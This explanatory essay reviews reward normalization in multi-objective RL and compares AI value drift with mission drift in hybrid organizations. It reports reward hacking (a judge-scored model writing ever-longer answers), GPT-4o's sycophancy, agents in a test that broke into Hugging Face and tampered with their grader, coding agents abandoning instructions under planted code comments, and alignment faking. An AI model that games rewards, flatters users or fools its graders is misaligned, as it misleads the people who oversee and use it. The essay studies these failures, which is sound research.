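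*CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a large reward can dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, and proposes a divisor based on correlations instead. But it keeps the summed reward in the numerator, and dividing all of a group's totals by a different number can't change which reward matters most within that group.

### A tiny reward that took over

A small reward can take over if the large one stops varying. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. Models earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. To speed up learning, Wang added a small reward for getting better at predicting what the simulation would show next. It could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1, so it looked harmless.

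Early in training, all four attempts at a task often failed and received the same task reward, so any differences in their total reward came from the small rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies those differences. If the small rewards were 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the advantages would be −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, and they would be the same if each reward were ten times smaller.

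The models ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Wang multiplied the prediction reward by 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the success rate ended at 1 percent or less each time. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the models did about as well as those trained without the prediction reward. The two larger models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, improved at the tasks for a while before they collapsed, so a developer who checked them early would have seen nothing wrong.

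Wang preregistered the experiments and changed one thing at a time, so they are strong evidence for the mechanism. The result also resembles mission drift more closely than most training failures do, because a minor objective displaced the main one without anyone deciding to give it more weight.

Removing the division isn't a general cure, though. Liu and colleagues also removed it when training a small model to call outside software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, of 0 or 1, checked their format. Without the division, none of the trained model's answers had the correct format, compared with 76 percent under ordinary GRPO. This is probably because the reward differences were small when only the format varied within a group, which made the updates small too. The division can make a small reward count for more, which helps when developers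 want the model to earn that reward but is dangerous if the model can earn it without doing the task.

### Whether a mastered objective can dominate

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, make a claim that seems to contradict this arithmetic. They trained a model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars in pictures, rewarding it separately for the right answer and the right format. Models learn the format quickly. Zhu and colleagues write that the format reward may then dominate the total and weaken the influence of the accuracy reward.

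A reward that every answer in a group earns may well make up most of the total, but it has no effect on training because subtracting the group's mean removes it. The same is true of a reward that no answer earns. Wang derives this result for a small reward that has stopped varying.

The claim is closer to the truth when the model almost always earns the reward. If 99 percent of answers have the right format, all eight answers will have it in about 92 percent of groups of eight, and the format reward will have no effect in those groups. It can still have a large effect in the rest. Suppose seven of eight answers have the right format and four are accurate. The answer with the wrong format is 0.875 below the average for format, while every answer is 0.5 above or below the average for accuracy, so format counts 1.75 times as much as accuracy for that answer.

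Zhu and colleagues propose normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does. Because separate normalization magnifies rare failures, format would count 2.65 times as much as accuracy for the answer in this group with the wrong format. Their remedy would therefore worsen the problem they describe. Yet it raised accuracy in all six of their comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points, so it may help for another reason, such as balancing the rewards better early in training, when many answers still had the wrong format.

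Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that an objective close to its maximum can keep substantial influence if its rewards still vary within groups.

A reward has the same immediate effect whether every answer earns it or none does, but the risks differ. If a model begins to lose a skill it has mastered, some of its answers will fail, the reward will vary again, and training will strengthen the skill. If the model never shows a skill even by chance, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, and the objective can stay neglected throughout training.

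### When one objective is easier than the other

One reward can be easier to earn than another even when both have equal influence. Liu and colleagues trained three models on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The table shows their results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long before training | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
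|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both objectives with all three models, but every trained model was less accurate on AIME than before training. In the smallest model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while accuracy fell and later only partly recovered. Some loss was probably unavoidable, since hard problems may need long solutions. Accuracy often rose on easier problems. On AMC, a less difficult competition, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 percent with GDPO.

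Developers can give length less weight when it takes over, but its influence may not fall in proportion. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference to how many answers were too long, and only 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit on AIME.

GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller on other tasks. In the tool-calling experiment, averaged over five runs, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. In a programming experiment with three rewards, models trained with the two methods solved about the same number of problems, but those trained with GDPO wrote programs with fewer bugs. All these models were small compared with the most capable current systems, where the effects could be larger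 or smaller.

### Making one reward depend on another

Developers can also replace a weighted sum with a constraint, which requires a minimum score on one objective before the other counts. In the first example, requiring both scores to be at least 0.4 excludes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and leaves the balanced option, which no weighted sum would select.

Liu and colleagues tried something close to this by giving the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above its level before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, still far below the original 85.6 percent. Changing the weight on length also had more predictable effects under this rule.

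*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to combine a reward for the right final answer with a reward for good reasoning, as judged by another language model. Neither reward worked well alone. With only the reward for right answers, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3 percent and later fell to 43.0. During the same training, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent because more groups of answers were entirely right or entirely wrong.

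When the model was trained only on the reward for reasoning, its accuracy reached 44.0 percent and then collapsed to 2.4 percent. Its answers had become longer and longer, and the second model that judged them gave them full marks. Training a model only on another model's scores can therefore move it far from what its developers want.

PAPO normalizes the correctness and reasoning rewards separately and compares reasoning only among correct answers, so a long wrong answer gains nothing from a high score from the judge. Accuracy reached 51.3 percent. Multiplying the two rewards also gave wrong answers no credit but reached only 46.7 percent, so the separate normalization seems to have mattered as well. Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO beat the method without a reasoning reward in 28 of 30 comparisons.

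Constraints still require someone to choose the minimum, and a conditional reward has no effect on problems that the model never solves. Tan and colleagues' rule, for example, does nothing to improve the reasoning in a group with no correct answers.

### When neither reward measures the real goal

Joarder and colleagues' two rewards also show that balance isn't enough. Each reward failed when used alone. With only the agreement reward, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8 percent to zero within 20 steps, as the model settled on answers that agreed with one another but were wrong. With only the confidence reward, the model wrote short, confident templates that never reached an answer.

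Combining the two rewards with separate normalization delayed the failure, because an answer that exploited one reward often scored badly on the other. Accuracy still fell from 56.6 to 1.1 percent between steps 240 and 260. An extra penalty on changes to the 2 percent of tokens most responsible for the model's growing certainty kept accuracy at 64.9 percent until training ended at step 340.

The developers in this experiment wanted correct answers, but neither the agreement reward nor the confidence reward measured correctness. No weighting of the two could have fixed that. A developer who saw both rewards rising would have had good reason to think training was going well.

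### Leaving the choice of weights until later

All the methods described so far fix the trade-off before or during training. Developers can instead train a policy (the rule a system uses to choose its actions) that takes the objectives' weights as an input. A user could then set the same robot to favor speed on one trip and low energy use on the next.

A policy trained to handle a range of trade-offs between objectives can lose part of that range during training. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied a common way of reusing old experience. If a simulated one-legged robot had to balance speed against energy use but fell over after a few steps, the method recorded the resulting trade-off as though someone had requested it. After many falls, the records covered only a narrow range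 of requests, and the robot performed badly on the others.

In tests on 36 combinations of algorithm and simulated task, this relabeling made results worse in 19 and better in one. With relabeling, a policy achieved less than 90 percent of what it would have achieved without it on 69 percent of possible requests. Averaging each recorded trade-off with the original request, with three-quarters of the weight on the request, cut that share to 6 percent and returned 16 of the 19 harmed combinations to normal.

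The experiment used simulated robots, so its percentages are weak evidence about language models. But it identifies a cause of takeover unrelated to the weights. The users' requests had covered the full range of trade-offs, but the system's records of its own behaviour narrowed that range.

LEMUR addresses a different problem, which is that developers may not know how to score an objective. It learns from several teachers who compare pairs of short recordings and choose the better one. In a simulated Moon landing, for example, one teacher prefers precise landings and the other prefers saving fuel. LEMUR trains a separate reward model for each teacher, then trains six policies, each with a different weighting of the teachers.

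In these experiments, merging both teachers' choices into one reward model produced almost no progress, while LEMUR performed nearly as well as a system that knew the teachers' true preferences. This supports keeping conflicting feedback separate. However, the comparison makes LEMUR look somewhat better than it is, because Adikari and colleagues scored each teacher on whichever of the six policies served that teacher best. Both teachers can score well this way even if no single policy satisfies them both. Most of the teachers were also computer programs, and in the one test with people, two of the researchers acted as the teachers and made 200 comparisons each.

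### Who sets the weights

Normalizing each reward separately brings its influence closer to the weight the developer gave it, but the developer still has to choose the weights. Joarder and colleagues gave their two rewards equal weights and tested no others. Equal weighting is also a choice, and its effect depends on how the developer divides the objectives into rewards. If two of three equally weighted rewards measure nearly the same thing, the normalized total has a correlation of about 0.89 with that objective and 0.45 with the other. A company that scored a chatbot on helpfulness, user satisfaction and safety might in effect be counting helpfulness twice.

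Some researchers let an algorithm adjust the weights. Wang and colleagues multiply each objective's weight by the fraction of its maximum reward that the model isn't yet getting. In their maths experiments, this method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, mostly without much loss on the easier objectives.

The same rule could be a mistake for safety. If a model earned 98 percent of its safety reward and 40 percent of its correctness reward, the simplest version of the rule would divide the weight on safety by 50 and leave correctness with 60 percent of its weight. If the two weights had started equal, correctness would have 30 times the weight of safety, even though the remaining safety failures might be the ones that matter most. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it has learned, and that the model may be unable to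 earn the rest of a reward. An objective the model can't improve on would keep a large weight indefinitely.

LEMUR learns from feedback what each teacher wants, but not how much weight to give each teacher relative to the others. Adikari and colleagues leave that to the stakeholders, each of whom picks the policy they like best from the finished set. This works if everyone can run their own copy. If they have to share one robot, or a company offers everyone the same chatbot, somebody still has to decide whose choice to use.

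## Whether the findings on organizations carry over to AI systems

When a company offers everyone the same chatbot, its employees choose the rewards used to train the chatbot, and the company has its own reasons to favour some objectives over others. The chatbot could therefore drift because of how training works, because of what the company wants, or both. Research on hybrid organizations applies more directly to what the company wants.

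### What organizations and AI systems have in common

Organizations and AI systems both respond to feedback that captures some goals better than others. A lender can measure its profit more easily than its social results. Similarly, a program can check at once whether a model has solved a maths problem, but scoring honesty or good judgment is much harder. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares AI systems that complete tasks while breaking rules with organizations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, and cites Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on employees with several tasks.

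Brennan and colleagues open with an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During a test, about 1,200 AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) found a way to exchange messages, although each was supposed to work alone. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Outside investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Employees who game a target do something similar, but Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident doesn't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour.

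A model, like an organization, can also keep stating a goal that it no longer pursues. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models take over a simulated investment fund whose instructions were to cut emissions for a while and then maximize profit. Most of the models correctly identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable shares. But they kept the low-emission shares the fund already held, even though they had been instructed to use the whole budget.

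### Where the comparison breaks down

People in an organization have their own goals and can resist a change in its mission. A board member can object to a sale, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023. A model has no staff who could resign when its rewards change, but it might still resist. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) discusses the possibility that a model recognizes that it is in training and pretends to share its developers' aims so that training doesn't change its preferences. But this would protect bad goals as well as good ones.

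A hybrid organization also has to earn enough to survive. An AI model doesn't, but its developer has to pay for staff and computers, so commercial pressure acts on the people who choose the training rewards and decide what to release. Most explanations of mission drift in microfinance involve investors, competitors and newly hired bankers. These groups have counterparts at AI companies, but they affect the models only indirectly.

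A lender changes as its staff come and go, but a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, stay the same until someone trains it again. Its developer can also keep a copy and return to it later, whereas a lender cannot restore the staff it had decades ago.

Even the two-task model carries over only partly to AI systems. In that model, noisy measurement lowers the best bonus only because the employee dislikes uncertain pay. An AI model presumably doesn't share that dislike, so its developers could reward a noisily measured objective at full strength, and the noise would mainly slow down learning. This is an inference from the two-task model and would need to be tested. Biased measures seem more dangerous than noisy ones, because an AI model can learn to score well on them without doing what its developers want.

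### The GPT-4o update

People use "drift" for three changes in AI. Training can shift a model's priorities, an agent can stray from its instructions during one long task, and successive versions of a model can move away from the company's stated aims. The best-documented case of a shift during training also shows how a shift between versions can begin.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

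OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The resulting behavior also went against the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

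This is close to what people who expect mission drift would predict. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, whereas it may take months to see whether advice was good. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI reported no test in which it removed only the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift the reward caused.

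The decision to release the update was a more familiar kind of mistake. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before the launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. A lender's board might similarly dismiss a social worker's misgivings because the accounts look healthy.

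By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Mission drift is a lasting shift, so the episode is only evidence of how drift between versions could start. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If each version of a model were slightly more agreeable than the last, a developer that compared each version only with the one before could miss a large total change. To detect this, researchers would have to ask every version the same questions over several years.

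### Drift within one long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to their instructions over a long task. Each agent managed a simulated portfolio and received one goal at the start, either to minimize carbon emissions or to maximize profit. It then received news articles and emails from stakeholders in favor of the other goal. The researchers compared the share of its budget that the agent invested as instructed with and without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gave a drift score of 0.2.

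Four models with plainly stated instructions to cut emissions had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37 when they received messages arguing for profit. When the goals were reversed, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.93, so the agents drifted further from profit than toward it. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models' preferences or differences between the two sets of messages caused this gap. Telling an agent that it had a "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in both directions.

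In another test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions, much like a charity that sets up a business to fund its mission. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents more often failed to sell their old shares than bought the wrong new ones. They may have been copying their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced that behaviour with random text, the agents often continued the meaningless pattern, whereas filler of the same length had much less effect. But most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

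Newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better when Menon and colleagues ran the same simulation with them, and none drifted noticeably during 30 rounds of pressure. Several did drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had departed from its goal. In the trading tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task. A new employee can similarly pick up a predecessor's bad habits from the files, but can also ask a colleague whether the files are right.

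Drift can also go against efficiency or profit. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an instruction and filled the program they were working on with code comments containing arguments against that instruction. When the instruction was to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini had broken it in every run by the ninth of twelve requests. The agents were generally much more likely to abandon instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than instructions that protected them. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, as it moved away from privacy when the comments included the argument that raw user data was more useful.

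Whether GPT-5 mini drifted depends on whose goal counts. The customer who wrote the instruction would say it did, but a developer that had trained it to value security might say it kept to its mission. Either way, the behaviour is risky, because someone who can add comments to a program could invent a security problem to make an agent disobey its instructions.

None of these experiments changed the models' parameters. A new task starts with the same model and no record of earlier tasks, so drift of this kind lasts only if one agent passes its record to another or a developer uses the record for training.

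### Comparing the defences

Several AI training methods resemble the defences that researchers recommend to hybrid organizations. These resemblances are inferences, because the AI experiments didn't include organizations.

Training AI systems on written principles most resembles socialization. Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts similar to those in a blackmail test made the model blackmail people less often in that test, but didn't improve its behaviour on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably did improve behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the training material. Anthropic also had the impression that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can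 work better than using examples alone, and that combining the two works best.

Caja Los Andes also taught its recruits both its aims and its way of working, so the comparison is reasonable. But Los Andes chose recruits without earlier careers, whereas a model has already learned from an enormous amount of other people's text before a company teaches it any principles. The evidence also comes from a developer's tests of its own model, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

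Introducing values at the start of training is more like social imprinting. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about a tenth of the documents a model learned from. One version received them throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and another received them only near the end. In moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the early version chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. However, it was no better than the late version at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

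The economic cost of social imprinting has no clear counterpart in this experiment. French WISEs lost production time when they gave workers more counselling, but the reflections added only about 0.55 percent to the training text, and the early version kept its general abilities. However, its advantage in the dilemmas depended on later training that matched the reflections. Similarly, a founder's emphasis on the mission may have little effect if later managers train the staff in something else.

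Fixed prohibitions differ from the guardrails at Digital Divide Data, where a guardrail was usually a person who objected, after which the leaders reconsidered. A prohibition settles the question in advance, like a rule that forbids a branch to make large loans. Brennan and colleagues show the risk in a mathematical model. An agent that can never take a certain action is safe if people always disapprove of it, but fails if they sometimes want it. A strong initial bias against the action is a compromise. If people never approve of the action, the bias cuts expected violations over 139 occasions from 4.5 to 0.014, but if they sometimes do, the bias makes the agent much slower to learn that.

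OpenAI's expert testers were closer to guardrails, except that the company could ignore them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even if user tests looked good. This would protect users only if the people judging the behaviour can resist those who want to launch.

### Whether early values survive later rewards

A developer may teach a model good conduct and then train it for months on tasks whose rewards ignore conduct. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, an agent estimates from experience how often people reward breaking a rule, and breaks it that often. Suppose people have rewarded it h times for keeping the rule, and later training has rewarded breaking the rule n times. If the agent started with no leaning either way, the probability that it breaks the rule next time is

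(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

After 100 lessons in keeping the rule, the probability that the agent breaks it is about 1 percent. Ten contrary lessons raise that to about 10 percent, and 100 raise it to 50 percent. The table shows how many contrary lessons it takes before the agent breaks the rule at least half the time, and how many before it has probably broken the rule at least once.

| Lessons in keeping the rule | Contrary lessons until it breaks the rule half the time | Contrary lessons until a first violation is likely |
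|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times as much early training therefore delays the first violation only about ninefold. Many copies of a model also run at once. With 100 copies and 100 early lessons, the chance that at least one copy breaks the rule on the first occasion is about 63 percent.

These results assume that the agent gives every lesson equal weight. If each new lesson instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome, seven contrary lessons reverse its behaviour, however long the early training lasted. Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks, which they trained about 139 times on each situation before rewarding only the task. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12 percent of the time after 21 contrary lessons per situation. Networks that learned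 only from the newest example broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four.

Bad early lessons also last. When the researchers first rewarded only the task, the network with the full history still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time after much longer training in good conduct.

Experiments on language models suggest the same, though less precisely. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove through later training than behaviour learned after pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning, or training on a smaller set of examples, quickly erases what a model learned in earlier fine-tuning but has much less effect on what it learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* found that including text about well-behaved AI in pretraining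 still improved a model's behaviour after later training.

Minder and colleagues continued training their finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. All the models became worse at following the constitution, but those with early reflections still followed it better than the others. All of them also became much less resistant to harmful requests. On one test, the success rate of such requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the chemistry training restored both the models' adherence to the constitution and their resistance to harmful requests. Continuing to teach values may therefore matter as much for preserving them as teaching them early.

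Training a model on chemistry doesn't reward it for abandoning its values, though. *Value Drifts* (2025) comes closer to testing that. Models were first trained on example answers, which largely set their values, and then on preferences between pairs of answers. The usual preference data barely changed those values, but pairs designed to differ widely in values could override them. Early values seem to survive later feedback much better when it is neutral toward them than when it goes against them.

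There is still little evidence about reinforcement learning on a competing objective, which resembles the situation of most hybrid organizations. Minder and colleagues call the effect of such training on their method an open problem, and Brennan and colleagues haven't yet tested their predictions on a language model.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

Brennan and colleagues propose training a language model on tasks that pair a goal with a rule of conduct. They would vary the order of the two kinds of training and whether the model continues to be trained on old examples. They wouldn't vary how accurately evaluators score conduct, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model neglects a goal because it is harder to measure.

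A fuller experiment could use a model that answers customers' questions for an online shop. It would earn one reward for making a sale and another for telling customers about a product's faults. The researchers would write the product descriptions, so they would know every fault. They could then vary three things separately:

- Strength: the reward for a sale is equal to the reward for disclosure, three times as large, or ten times as large.
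- Measurement: the disclosure score is always right, wrong 20 percent of the time, or wrong 40 percent of the time.
- Order: the model learns disclosure first, sales first, or both together, with the same total amount of training.

This gives 27 combinations, or 135 training runs if the researchers repeat each one five times. They would also have to correct for scoring errors weakening the incentive to be honest. If the score is wrong 20 percent of the time, an honest answer earns the reward with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.2. The average gain from honesty then falls from 1 to 0.6, so the researchers would have to multiply the reward by about 1.67 to compensate. With 40 percent errors, they would have to multiply it by 5. They would also need to train without normalizing the rewards, because normalization would change their relative influence again.

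The researchers would test the models on new products whose faults would cost the shop a sale, and check the answers against the true list of faults. They could also raise the value of the sale to see whether the model hides more faults. They could then continue training on sales alone and record how long each model keeps disclosing faults.

If noisy scores made the models less honest even at equal strength, the argument about measurement would apply to AI more directly than the two-task model suggests. If only strength mattered, developers would need to get the rewards right but could worry less about the order of training. If models that learned disclosure first kept a lasting advantage, that would support the comparison with social imprinting. The researchers should also try a score that reliably catches safety faults but never checks durability, since this bias may do more harm than random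 errors.

Studying drift between versions would need a different experiment, because such drift depends on what companies choose to release. Researchers could train several slightly different versions, let users pick their favourite, and build the next set from it. After ten rounds, they could compare the final version with one from a second series in which expert testers could veto the users' choice.
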